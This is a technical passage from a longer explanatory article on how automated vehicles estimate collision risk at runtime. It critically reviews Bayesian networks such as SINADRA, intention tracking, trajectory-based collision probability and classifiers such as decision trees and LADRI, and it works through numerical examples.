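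Small tables also make the calculation fast. Answering a query by adding up the probabilities of every complete situation that fits the evidence soon takes too long, so standard algorithms sum out one variable at a time and handle only a few connected variables at once. Their running time depends mainly on the size of the largest group of variables they must consider together, which stays small in a sparse network even when the network has many nodes. Díaz de León Torres and colleagues caution that a big network can still use a lot of computing power.

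Measured quantities such as speed and distance are also difficult to handle. Engineers usually divide them into ranges or describe them with a standard formula, according to *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025). Finer ranges lose less information but need more table rows and more data to fill them.

### SINADRA, from situation to risk

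SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment) is the most direct application of these ideas to dynamic risk assessment. In *SINADRA*, Reich and Trapp (2020) set out to imitate how people reason about risk with uncertain knowledge. An earlier method from their institute, Fraunhofer IESE in Germany, had to work in many different situations, so it ignored road structure, lighting, weather, traffic rules and interactions between road users. Schneider and colleagues explain that SINADRA adds these features because risk depends on them.

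Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the idea into open-source software with four steps:

1. **Situation class detection.** The software recognises what kind of situation the ego vehicle is in, such as following another car.
2. **Intent prediction.** A Bayesian network estimates how likely the other road user is to behave in different ways, for example to brake or to keep its speed.
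3. **Trajectory distributions.** The software turns the predicted behaviour into a range of possible movements, with a probability for each.
4. **Risk assessment.** From these movements it calculates the risk to the ego vehicle.

In its second step, SINADRA differs from most other methods by looking for causes that come before an action such as braking. Other methods usually predict from how a road user is moving now, so they can respond to braking only once it has begun.

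In the car-following example from the beginning, the lead car had a 0.1 probability of braking, so the chance of contact was also 0.1 if the ego vehicle did nothing. Now suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing in front of the lead car, and the network's table raises the probability of braking to 0.6. The chance of contact also rises to 0.6, although neither car has changed its speed and the TTC is still 4 s. With this estimate, the ego vehicle can ease off before the lead car's brake lights come on.

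How the third step produces its movements is a subject of its own, as are networks that follow a situation over time.

Reich and colleagues demonstrated the software in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, by estimating the risk that a car in front would brake. The example shows that the four steps work together as a program to turn a simulated scene into a risk estimate, but it can't establish that the estimate is right. Testing that would require comparing the predicted risks with how often collisions follow over many drives, then repeating the comparison in real traffic, where drivers brake for reasons that no simulator includes.

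*ReSonAte* (2021) uses a different sort of model. It calculates risk from diagrams that link threats, safety measures and possible consequences, with probabilities that depend on the state of the vehicle and its surroundings. In CARLA, its estimated likelihood of a collision correlated strongly with the collisions that occurred, though this doesn't establish that the estimated probabilities matched the actual collision rates.

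Other designs have since used SINADRA. *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) feeds a SINADRA network's prediction of another road user's behaviour into the software that controls the ego vehicle's motion. The controller keeps the probability of breaking a safety constraint below a chosen limit, and an emergency braking system takes over if a constraint is broken anyway.

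Fraunhofer reports that the approach works very well in warehouses and that Hitachi plans to use it in driverless forklifts. People's movements are much easier to predict in a warehouse, because the system can know each worker's task and where people have walked before. Fraunhofer described the method as still in development for complex road traffic.

### A route planner with invented probabilities

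A Bayesian network can also help a vehicle avoid risky situations. Mokhtari and Wagner (2021), in *Don't Get Yourself into Trouble! Risk-aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, used one to choose a route, a day or a time of travel. Their network estimates the probability of hitting a pedestrian from four inputs: the number of pedestrians within 20 m, the day of the week, whether it is night, and the weather. They knew of no published accident data from which to build an accurate network, so they designed a simple one and chose all its probabilities arbitrarily.

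For each second of a drive, they multiplied the accident probability by a loss of $10 million for every pedestrian nearby. With 10 people around the vehicle and an accident probability of 0.0001, the risk for that second would be $10,000. Adding up these risks gives the risk of the whole drive. Crowds dominate the result because the number of pedestrians affects both the probability and the loss, which is calculated as though a single accident killed everyone within 20 m.

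Mokhtari and Wagner used CARLA to simulate three routes between the same two points, on seven days and at seven times of day, and averaged 100 runs for each of the 147 combinations. They then hid the results for one day and time and let the planner pick a route based on the average risk at all the others. They did the same for choosing a day and a time.

| Choice | Options | Planner picked the lowest-risk option | Random choice |
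|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 3 | 98% | 33% |
| Day | 7 | 88% | 14% |
| Time | 7 | 72% | 14% |

These high percentages measure how regular the model's own output is from one day or hour to the next, because the "lowest-risk option" was the one to which the same model gave the lowest risk. The researchers had also written rush hours and weekend shopping crowds into the simulation. When they earlier applied the procedure to real pedestrian counts, it picked the best time in only 19% of cases. They blame the narrow range of times in that data, from 8:45 to 17:45.

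The simulated vehicle never hit a pedestrian. This is little evidence of how well the network works, because a separate controller, trained by trial and error, avoided pedestrians on both risky and safe routes.

Mokhtari and Wagner's arbitrary figure of $10 million scales every risk equally, so it doesn't affect the decisions of a planner that only compares options. Their arbitrary probabilities can affect those decisions, although they argue otherwise. For example, a daytime drive might pass 10 pedestrians and a night drive 4. Nobody had measured how much darkness raises the chance of an accident per drive. If it doubles the chance, the night drive has the lower risk (a score of 8 against 10). If it triples the chance, the daytime drive does (10 against 12).

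### A network against fixed rules

A better test is to compare a network with other models on the same traffic. Talluri, Madsen and Weidl (2025) did this in *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* for cut-ins, in which another car moves into the ego vehicle's lane. Their network updates ten times a second. Its three parts estimate the probability that the other car is changing lanes, check the sideways gap, and check TTC.

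The lane-change estimate is the product of two smooth curves, one for the other car's sideways speed and one for its sideways distance. The speed factor is about 0.06 for a car that isn't drifting and 0.84 for one drifting towards the ego vehicle at 0.5 m/s. With a fixed threshold, the speed factor would stay the same until the drift reached a certain speed and then jump.

Talluri and colleagues added their network to an existing model of a careful human driver. In a simulator from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, they compared the combined model with the original driver model and three others: a model based on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, the centre's "fuzzy" safety model, which grades danger by degrees, and RSS. The table shows the share of simulated cut-ins that ended in a crash.

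| Model | Ego vehicle at 10–60 km/h | Ego vehicle at 70–130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 6.81% | 9.22% |
| RSS | 5.52% | 10.62% |
| Fuzzy safety model | 5.66% | 11.75% |
| UN regulation | 14.14% | 20.43% |
| Careful human driver | 23.40% | 25.30% |

The network had far fewer crashes than the driver model it builds on, mainly because it recognised a lane change at least 1.5 s earlier. Compared with RSS, it had slightly fewer crashes at high speed and slightly more at low speed, but these differences depend on which combinations of speed and distance the simulator runs through. Every scenario also contained a cut-in, so a model that braked whenever a neighbouring car moved slightly sideways would do well in this test, even though it would brake far too often on a real motorway.

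It is also debatable how much of the improvement comes from probabilities. The parts of the network that check the sideways gap and TTC can only output 0 or 1. TTC counts as safe above 2 s and unsafe below, just as in a Boolean rule. Only the lane-change estimate has values in between, and Talluri and colleagues fitted its curves to data from one case, in which the ego vehicle was travelling at 100 km/h and the other car at 60 km/h.

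Other recent work has involved less testing. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a network that turns weather, road type and speed into a confidence score, which is not yet a probability of collision. In a demonstration much like SINADRA's, the researchers simulated valet parking and updated the score as they changed the weather during the drive.

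### Do the arrows show causes?

Several of these projects describe their networks as causal. Fraunhofer, for instance, describes "causal Bayesian networks" that let a system understand its changing surroundings. But the mathematics alone doesn't justify calling a network causal. Gansch and colleagues point out that the modeller can freely choose the direction of the arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network, because Bayes' rule can always reverse a relationship.

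In the pedestrian example, the arrow could instead run from the report to the intention. Near a crossing, the tables would then give a probability of 0.38 for the report, 0.63 for an intention to cross if there is a report, and 0.10 if there is not. The network would still give the same answer to every question about what the car observes, so no amount of such data could show which arrow is right.

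The original and reversed networks give different answers when somebody intervenes. Suppose a friend calls from across the street and the pedestrian looks round. The detector reports "facing the road", but for a reason unrelated to wanting to cross, so the probability that the pedestrian intends to cross should stay at 0.30. The original network gives 0.30 if we cut the arrow into the report, which is the standard way to represent an intervention, while the reversed network gives 0.63.

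Gansch and colleagues give an example in which the mistake makes a car less safe. In their illustrative network, weather affects both the brightness of an object and how well a camera system detects it. Bright objects tend to be detected well, but only because of the weather. High brightness itself makes detection worse. An engineer who relied on the correlation and brightened the images would slightly raise the share of missed objects, from 5.5% to 5.66%. Aiming for medium brightness, based on the causal analysis, would instead lower it slightly, to 5.39%.

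Algorithms can infer the direction of some causal arrows from patterns of independence among three or more variables. Experiments can settle others, although many would be unethical on a public road. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to take the probabilities from data, since people are prone to bias when they estimate numbers. This seems sensible, and hardly anyone would dispute that rain affects grip and not the other way round. But each arrow an expert draws is still an assumption, and so is leaving out any common cause.

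For a system that only warns drivers, the difference between correlation and causation may not matter much. It estimates how likely a collision is given what it observes, and correlations can provide that as long as conditions stay similar. A vehicle that uses the network to choose its own actions is intervening, so it must predict the effects of braking or turning. Drivers brake hard mostly when they are already in trouble, so hard braking may be correlated with collisions in recorded traffic. A planner that treated this correlation as causal would avoid braking in an emergency.

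In *CRRL*, Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026) use a network this way. When a simulated car has crashed, left the road or got stuck, the network estimates the probability of a collision for each possible way out. In their example, the probability is 0.72 for reversing with the wheel turned and 0.35 for reversing straight, so the car reverses straight. They acknowledge that they use ordinary conditional probabilities from driving logs to approximate what would happen if the car took each action. The approximation holds only if the network accounts for everything that influenced both the action and the outcome in those logs.

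They tested the system in CARLA on a straight road, at a roundabout and at a T-junction, with 20 drives for each version. A driving policy trained with rewards from the network earned higher rewards, drove further and went faster than the original policy with the same recovery routine. The researchers weigh an increased collision rate against these gains. The comparison also doesn't show what the network contributed, because the improved policy had extra practice at driving with the recovery routine, and no version had that practice without the network.

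Table size is a problem for this network too. Its collision node depends on the speed and steering of both cars, the other car's acceleration, the distance between them, TTC, their relative position, whether they are approaching each other, and the difference in their headings. Even without the headings, there are 300,000 combinations, and driving logs are unlikely to cover them all. If the network can't evaluate the combination for an action, the software skips that action. If it skips every action, it takes the first one on its list, so the car may act without any estimate of risk in the least familiar situations.

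## How is other road users' behaviour predicted and turned into a collision probability?

Sensors can measure only the effects of a driver's intention to run a stop sign, such as the car not slowing down. These effects build up over several moments, but the pedestrian network described a single moment, so it must be extended to follow a driver over time.

### Tracking a hidden intention

The simplest extension is the hidden Markov model, which separated red-light violators from law-abiding drivers in an earlier example. Here the hidden state is the driver's intention, and the model has fixed probabilities for how the intention changes between time steps and for each measurement given that intention. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one.

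The software alternates between two calculations. The prediction step allows for a change of intention since the last measurement, and the update step applies Bayes' rule to the new measurement. Suppose 20% of drivers approaching a certain stop sign will not stop. The measured speed is one that 60% of these drivers would have at that distance, but only 10% of the drivers who will stop. An intention persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9. (All these numbers are invented.)

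1. **First update.** 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for "will not stop" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "will stop". The probability of "will not stop" is 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.60.
2. **Prediction.** 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.58.
3. **Second update, with the same likelihoods.** 0.58 × 0.6 = 0.348 and 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.042, so the probability is 0.348 ÷ 0.390 = 0.89.

If the driver now brakes and the two likelihoods swap, the probability falls to 0.42. If the model had ruled out changes of mind, it would have fallen only to 0.60. The persistence probability has to match the length of the time step. A value of 0.9 implies a change of mind about every ten seconds at one update a second, but about every second at ten updates a second.

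This small model counts two speed readings taken a tenth of a second apart as separate evidence although they are almost the same, which is the same problem as with the two detectors that shared a blurred image. A dynamic Bayesian network can correct this by repeating a Bayesian network at every time step, with arrows from each step to the next. It can have several hidden variables, and a hidden Markov model is the special case with only one. Driver models usually have layers for intention, physical state and noisy measurement. The true speed then depends on the previous speed as well as the intention, so the evidence about intention is whether the car has slowed since the last reading as much as a stopping car would have.

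### Comparing intention with what the rules expect

Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán (2013), in *Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety*, used such a network to estimate risk without predicting where the vehicles will go. They reasoned that most accidents come from driver error, so a situation is dangerous when a driver intends something other than what the traffic rules require. They applied the idea to junctions without traffic lights, with these variables for each vehicle:

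| Variable | Values | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to stop | Go or stop | Traffic rules, and the previous positions, speeds and courses of all vehicles |
| Intends to stop | Go or stop | The previous intention and the present expectation |
| Intended course | One of the permitted paths through the junction | The previous course, which persists with probability 0.9 |
| True position, heading and speed | Continuous | The previous state, the intended course and, for speed, the intention to stop |
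| Measured position, heading and speed | Continuous | The true values, with Gaussian (bell-curve) errors |

At a stop sign, the probability that a driver is expected to stop is 1 until the car reaches the junction. At a give-way line, the software calculates when each car would arrive at its present speed and finds the smallest time gap in front of a car with priority. It then uses published studies of the gaps drivers accept to get the probability that this gap is too short. A driver whose previous intention matches the present expectation has a 0.9 probability of complying. If the two differ, "go" and "stop" are equally likely.

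The risk is the probability that the driver should stop but intends to go, given all measurements so far. An exact calculation is impractical, so the software uses a particle filter. It keeps 400 guesses about the complete hidden state, uses the model to move each one forward in time, and gives more weight to those that fit the next measurement. A warning sounds when the risk exceeds 0.3 for any vehicle.

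This quantity differs from the probability of a collision. It is high for a driver who ignores a stop sign on an empty road and low for one who obeys every rule but skids on ice. The junction version also leaves out steering errors such as dangerous lane changes.

Lefèvre and colleagues first simulated a junction with stop signs on the minor road. In seven types of collision, a car without priority either ignored the stop sign or stopped and then pulled out in front of a car on the main road. They ran 240 collisions and 240 safe encounters, varying speeds and timing. The system raised no false alarms and detected every collision at least 0.6 s ahead, and 80% of them at least 2 s ahead. It detected drivers who ignored the stop sign about 1 s earlier, on average, than those who stopped first, because they were already approaching too fast. The latest detections all involved left turns across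 oncoming traffic, where no line marks where to wait and drivers behave in more varied ways.

In the field trials, two cars shared their positions and speeds by radio ten times a second at a T-junction with a give-way line. Six drivers took turns in both cars. The driver without priority was told only to carry out the manoeuvre in a way that felt dangerous or safe. In all 90 dangerous runs, the warning came early enough for a driver to brake and avoid a crash, and none of the 20 safe runs triggered it.

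These are good results, but the safe runs were easy. In the simulation, safe cars always passed the crossing point at least 3 s apart, so the tests lacked the tight but harmless gaps most likely to cause false alarms. With only 20 safe runs on the road, even a system with a 14% false-alarm rate would have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms.

### Three ways to predict a path

The more common method predicts where each road user will go and then checks for collisions. In their 2014 survey, Lefèvre and colleagues divide the prediction models into three families.

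Physics-based models assume that a road user's present motion will continue, for example at constant speed or a constant rate of turn. Many use a Kalman filter, which applies the predict-and-update cycle to continuous quantities such as position and speed and describes uncertainty with a Gaussian distribution. Repeating the prediction step without new measurements gives a mean position for each future moment, with uncertainty that grows over time. Physics-based models can't predict that a car will slow down, turn and then accelerate away.

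Manoeuvre-based models first identify what the driver is doing, such as turning left, and then predict a path to match. They can do this by comparing the car's movement so far with typical paths recorded earlier. This works over longer periods, but paths recorded at one junction are only useful at others with a similar layout.

Interaction-aware models also account for how road users influence each other. If every vehicle may influence every other, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of vehicles. Some models therefore assume that the surrounding traffic affects the vehicle of interest but is not affected by it. The 2014 survey described this family as still too slow to compute all possible paths in real time. Neural networks have since made real-time use possible. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes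 one type that draws complete traffic scenes at random and suits real-time use because the software can draw as many as time allows.

### The probability of a collision at one instant

The car-following example shows how a predicted path becomes a probability. The ego vehicle is 20 m behind a car and closing at 5 m/s, so the mean predicted gap after 3 s is 5 m. If the lead car's acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.9 m/s², the gap after 3 s has a standard deviation of about ½ × 0.9 × 3² = 4 m. A gap of zero or less means a collision. Zero is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, so if the gap follows a Gaussian distribution, the probability of a collision is 11%.

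The result depends strongly on the spread. The probability would be 0.6% with a standard deviation of 2 m and 27% with 8 m, although the most likely path is the same in all three cases.

A single Gaussian describes a driver with distinct options poorly. If a car may turn left or right, the average of the two paths goes straight ahead, which is neither option. A Gaussian mixture gives each option its own Gaussian, weighted by the option's probability. Suppose, as before, that the lead car carries on with probability 0.9 and brakes at 2 m/s² with probability 0.1. After 3 s of braking, the mean gap is −4 m. With the same standard deviation of 4 m, the chance that the gap is below zero is 84%, so the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.18.

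In two dimensions, two vehicles collide when their outlines overlap. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025) treats both vehicles as rectangles and defines the probability of collision at a given moment as the chance that they intersect, given the uncertainty about the other vehicle's position and heading. SINADRA needs a calculation of this kind to turn its predicted behaviours into risk, whereas set-based verification does not use probabilities.

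### Why an instant is not an interval

A warning system needs the probability of a collision within a period, say the next three seconds, and the probabilities at single instants do not determine it. For example, a prediction might contain ten equally likely futures, each with ten time steps, and let vehicles continue along their paths after they overlap. If each future contains a brief overlap at a different step, the probability of overlap is 10% at every step, but a collision at some point in the period is certain. If one future overlaps at all ten steps and the rest are safe, the probability at every step is still 10%, but the probability of a collision during the period is only 10%.

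| | Each future overlaps at a different step | One future overlaps at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at each step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Highest probability at any step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Treating the steps as independent, 1 − 0.9¹⁰ | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| **True probability over the interval** | **1** | **0.1** |

Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, point out that integrating the overlap probability over time doesn't give a probability, because the result is measured in seconds. Also, two outlines overlap only after the collision has happened, and a path that has crossed the ego vehicle and left is no longer counted.

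One way to estimate collision probability is to calculate how often another vehicle's predicted paths enter the ego vehicle's outline. For the front bumper, the entry rate is the probability density of the other vehicle at the bumper multiplied by its average inward speed there, with outward movement counted as zero. If the density is 0.05 per metre and the speed is 4 m/s, the rate is 0.2 per second, or a chance of about 2% in the next tenth of a second. Adding the rates for all four sides and integrating over three seconds gives the expected number of entries in that time.

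This number is never lower than the probability of at least one entry, so it is an upper bound on the collision probability. It exceeds that probability only when some paths enter more than once. In one simulation of 10 million paths, 45% hit the ego vehicle within 8 s, and only 0.2% of those entered its outline twice, so the bound was almost exact. Altendorfer and Wilkmann also derived an approximation that can run on a car's onboard computer. By carefully choosing the moments at which to evaluate it, they needed only 12 or 13 evaluations instead of 120.

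The rate also gives a probabilistic version of TTC, which is a distribution over possible collision times instead of a single time. In the paper's example of a vehicle straight ahead, the most likely collision time was earlier than the ordinary TTC, and the difference grew with the uncertainty about the other vehicle's motion.

Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, compared methods of calculating collision probability on 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One simulator. They found the correct probability for each manoeuvre by sampling 2,000 possible paths. Treating time steps as independent gave an average error of 0.450 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the highest probability at any instant, with the cars simplified to circles, gave 0.477. Their own method converts the overlap probability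 *p* at each moment into a collision rate, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and integrates that rate over time. Its average error was 0.065.

The formula is less general than its accuracy suggests. The ratio doesn't specify a unit of time, so the result changes if the calculation uses tenths of a second instead of seconds. The formula probably works here because overlaps in these manoeuvres last about a second, and it may need rescaling for slower or faster encounters. The test also treated the predicted paths as correct, so it checked the calculation but not whether drivers would behave as predicted.

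*Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) uses a survival function to combine instants, weighting each future collision by when it would occur. One of the function's parameters is the rate at which road users take action that avoids the collision.

### What happens if drivers are treated as independent?

Many predictors forecast each road user separately. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes the resulting prediction for a whole scene as the product of the individual distributions, p(s₁) × p(s₂) × … × p(sₙ). A joint prediction, p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), also describes how the road users' movements depend on each other.

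Lefèvre and colleagues warned in their junction study that assuming drivers act independently overestimates risk, because drivers watch each other. For example, if two drivers reach a junction together and each has a 50% chance of going first, assuming independence gives a 25% chance that both enter at once, but this rarely happens. Konstantinidis and colleagues note that the overestimate can make an automated vehicle brake unnecessarily hard.

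One remedy is to combine the separate predictions into scenes, each with one path per vehicle. With six possible paths for each of eight vehicles, there are about 1.7 million combinations, so the software keeps only the most probable. But the usual score for a scene is the product of the individual path probabilities, which again assumes that the vehicles move independently, so a scene in which two cars enter the junction together can still score highly. Konstantinidis and colleagues compare this method with networks trained on whole scenes, whose training error depends on how well all the predicted paths fit together.

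A similar assumption arises when software combines the risks from several road users. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), on robot navigation, combines the collision probabilities for individual obstacles, p₁, p₂…, using the formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which assumes that the obstacles move independently given their predictions. If two pedestrians each have a 10% chance of stepping out, the formula gives a 19% chance that at least one will. If they are walking together and will either both step out or both wait, the correct figure is 10%.

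Assuming independence can also make the estimate too low, as in the example of rain and road friction. If the car ahead and the car in the next lane both brake, the ego vehicle has no room to swerve. If each brakes with probability 0.1, assuming independence gives a 1% chance that both do, but the chance could be as high as 10% if both drivers are reacting to the same obstacle.

### Are learned predictors least reliable just before a crash?

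Recent neural networks produce the inputs for these calculations directly. *SAIL* (2026), for example, predicts several possible paths for a road user and gives each path a probability, as well as a position and spread at each moment. Software can then calculate the collision probability for each path over the whole interval and average the results, weighted by the path probabilities.

These networks learn from recorded traffic, nearly all of which ends safely, so they probably do worst at predicting the abnormal behaviour that precedes a crash. The results for *SAIL* partly support this. *SAIL* ranked recorded driving by the lowest TTC reached. In the riskiest 1% of cases, the best predicted path ended 1.50 m from the true position after 6 s, compared with 0.79 m outside the riskiest 5%. The error was 1.41 m for abrupt lane changes and 0.78 m for normal driving. After only 1 s, the errors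 were 0.21 m in the riskiest cases and 0.11 m in the rest, so the difference matters less for emergency braking than for planning several seconds ahead.

A larger error doesn't by itself make the risk estimate wrong, because the collision probability can still be correct if the predicted spread grows with the error. These figures measure only the best of the candidate paths, so they don't show whether the spread was wide enough. The riskiest cases also aren't necessarily abnormal, since some may be just steady driving close behind another car.

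*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) tested prediction in unfamiliar situations by withholding certain combinations of ego-vehicle behaviour and surrounding traffic from the training data. A leading predictor did 5.0% worse on such combinations in one setting and 14.7% worse in a harder one. Changes to the network reduced these losses to 2.8% and 11.5%. The losses are modest, but the test used unusual combinations of ordinary driving, which are very different from a crash.

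Poor predictions can also exaggerate danger. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) examined lane changes near crash scenes. None of the recorded lane changes ended in a crash, so every predicted collision was false. Small errors in the predicted path were enough to produce a false collision.

The most direct test used real accidents. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examined networks that predict future camera images instead of paths. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave these networks an image from shortly before each of 100 crashes and the path the ego vehicle actually took. Half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted the collision in only 9% and 12% of cases. In their generated images, the other vehicle sometimes vanished or matched the ego vehicle's speed so that the gap never closed.

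This strongly supports the objection, but the most common error was the ego vehicle leaving its prescribed path, which is only weak evidence of how well the models predict other drivers. A network that outputs paths may also fail less often than one that generates a whole video.

Adding accident videos to the training data helped a great deal. The new model predicted 86% of the collisions. It falsely predicted collisions in 8% of 50 safe clips from the same source and in at most 1% of 100 clips from ordinary driving data. Even 1% is high for continuous use, because crashes are so rare. The training videos came from the same collection as the test crashes, which probably gave the new model an advantage over the other two.

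Little crash data is in a form that path predictors can use. *Risk-Informed Diffusion Transformer for Long-Tail Trajectory Prediction in the Crash Scenario* (2025) trained a predictor on the paths of vehicles in crashes, but the only crashes available were rear-end collisions on motorways.

Some interaction-aware models treat colliding paths as unlikely because drivers usually avoid collisions. This removes many false alarms at junctions, but it also lowers the estimated risk when a driver hasn't seen the other car. Comparing what a driver intends to do with what the driver is expected to do avoids part of this problem, because it treats a broken rule as the warning sign. This works only if the model doesn't assume too strongly that drivers follow the rules.

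In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how useful predicted paths are for checking a planned path. They studied neural networks that use sensor data to plan a path and predict the movements of other road users. When a predicted path overlapped the planned one, the collision warning was usually correct. Most plans had no overlap, and comparing the paths did not show which of these plans were more dangerous.

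A small additional network was trained to estimate the risk from the planner's internal signals. In simulated emergencies, braking whenever this estimate was high cut one planner's collision rate from 63.9% to 26.5%. Adding the predicted paths as an input reduced it to 23.7%, so the paths still contributed some information. However, about half of the test situations led to a collision, which makes braking readily look better than it would in ordinary traffic.

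## What do decision trees and other classifiers learn about risk?

A classifier can estimate the level of risk from features of a situation without predicting anyone's path. It learns to do this from recorded situations, each labeled with a risk level such as "critical" or "harmless". It can't learn more about collisions than the labels contain, so the source of the labels matters at least as much as the type of classifier.

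### How a decision tree chooses a split

A decision tree sorts situations with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the TTC below 2 s?". To find the first question, the training algorithm tries every feature with every possible threshold and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is Gini impurity. If a share *p* of a group is critical and the rest is harmless, then:

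Gini impurity = 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)²

This is the chance that two random draws from the group have different labels. It is 0 for a group with a single label and 0.5 for an even mix of two labels.

Suppose 20 of 100 recorded situations are critical, and the algorithm tries a split at a TTC of 2 s (all numbers invented):

| Group | Situations | Critical | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 100 | 20 | 0.32 |
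| TTC below 2 s | 25 | 18 | 0.40 |
| TTC of 2 s or more | 75 | 2 | 0.05 |

Weighted by group size, the impurity after the split is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.14. The smaller group is more mixed than the original set, but the larger one is nearly pure, so the split more than halves the impurity. The algorithm then looks for the best split within each group, perhaps on whether the road is wet, and continues until the groups are pure enough or too small to divide. A new situation is assigned the risk of the group it ends up in. With only this split, that risk is 18 ÷ 25 = 72% or 2 ÷ 75 = 3%.

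A split at 3 s might put all 20 critical situations in a group of 40 and none in the other group of 60. Its impurity would be 0.20, so the algorithm would still choose the split at 2 s, even though that leaves two critical situations in the group that looks safe. Gini impurity gives equal weight to missed dangers and false alarms. Engineers can change this by giving critical situations more weight. If each one counts ten times, the impurity is 0.16 for the split at 2 s and 0.13 for the split at 3 s, so the tree chooses 3 s.

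### Forests, boosting and support vector machines

A single tree is unstable because changing a few training examples can alter the first split and everything below it. A random forest reduces this problem by training hundreds of trees, each on a random sample of the situations, and choosing each split from a random selection of features. The forest classifies a situation by majority vote, so if 350 of 500 trees classify it as critical, the forest does too.

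Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors that remain. XGBoost, a popular version, uses two numbers for each situation: *g*, the predicted probability minus the label (1 for critical, 0 for harmless), and *h*, the predicted probability multiplied by one minus itself. *G* and *H* are their sums over a group. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Two-dimensional ETTC–labeled longitudinal and lateral conflicts*, give the formula for the value of a split into a left and a right group:

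gain = ½ × [*G*ₗ² ÷ (*H*ₗ + λ) + *G*ᵣ² ÷ (*H*ᵣ + λ) − (*G*ₗ + *G*ᵣ)² ÷ (*H*ₗ + *H*ᵣ + λ)] − γ

The settings λ and γ discourage splits that bring little benefit. In the example, suppose the model starts by predicting 0.20 for every situation, and λ and γ are zero. The split at 2 s gives *G* = −13 and *H* = 4 for the short-TTC group, and *G* = 13 and *H* = 12 for the other group. Its gain is 28.2, compared with 18.8 for the split at 3 s. The tree then shifts each group's log odds by −*G* ÷ *H*, multiplied by a learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the predicted risk rises from 0.20 to 0.26 in the first group and falls to 0.18 in the second, and the next tree starts from these predictions.

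A support vector machine represents each situation as a point, with one axis per feature, and finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Only the points at or inside the margin, the support vectors, determine where the boundary lies. If no boundary separates the classes cleanly, a setting called *C* controls how heavily errors count relative to the width of the margin. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are, allows the boundary to curve. Because the method depends on distances between points, the features need comparable scales. Otherwise the kinetic energy of a 1,500 kg car at 20 m/s, which is 300,000 J, would outweigh a TTC of a few seconds.

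Each method suits different shapes of boundary between risky and safe situations. On a plot of gap against closing speed, "TTC below 2 s" is the area below a sloping line, because the gap at the limit is twice the closing speed. A support vector machine can represent that line directly. A tree that receives only the gap and the closing speed has to approximate it with a stepped boundary, since each split tests one feature. If TTC is also a feature, the tree needs only one split.

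These methods are all less readable than a single tree. An alarm from one tree comes with a short list of conditions, such as a TTC below 2 s on a wet road. A forest produces hundreds of such lists, boosting adds up hundreds of small corrections, and a support vector machine with a kernel compares the situation with many stored examples. *Identifying policy-relevant traffic crash risk factors in Cheongju, South Korea* describes these methods as trading some interpretability for flexibility. Patel (2024), in *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, rates the interpretability of forests as excellent and notes that they can rank features by importance. But an overall ranking doesn't explain why a forest raised a particular alarm.

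### LADRI on a simulated motorway

Patel's LADRI framework predicts severity and controllability during the drive, each in four classes from 0 (best) to 3 (worst). These are two of the three factors in ISO 26262, and Patel fixes the third, exposure, at its highest level. An earlier version, in Patel and Liggesmeyer's *LADRI* (2024), relied on neural networks, and they acknowledged its lack of explanations as a limitation. Patel later compares a neural network with boosted trees, a random forest and a support vector machine.

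The data came from a simulated car with adaptive cruise control that followed another car on a motorway. Every 0.1 s, the simulation recorded the measurements from which Patel calculated eight features:

- **Time:** TTC, time to stop, and time to escape sideways
- **Distance:** the minimum distance to avoid a crash (the RSS formula), a recommended safety distance, and stopping distance
- **Impact:** required deceleration and kinetic energy

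Patel trained and tested the models on an S-shaped road, where the lead car's speed varied between 3 and 35 m/s and included emergency braking. After tuning, they reached these accuracies:

| Model | Severity | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Random forest | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Support vector machine | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Neural network | 91.0% | 86.9% |

For validation, Patel used four new scenarios on a straight road with a heavier ego vehicle: the ego vehicle accelerates unintentionally, the lead car brakes hard on a slippery road, another car cuts in, or the car ahead leaves the lane. The boosted trees' predictions mostly matched the labels, with some errors during abrupt manoeuvres. For example, when the lead car braked hard at 27 m/s, the model predicted the worst controllability class late.

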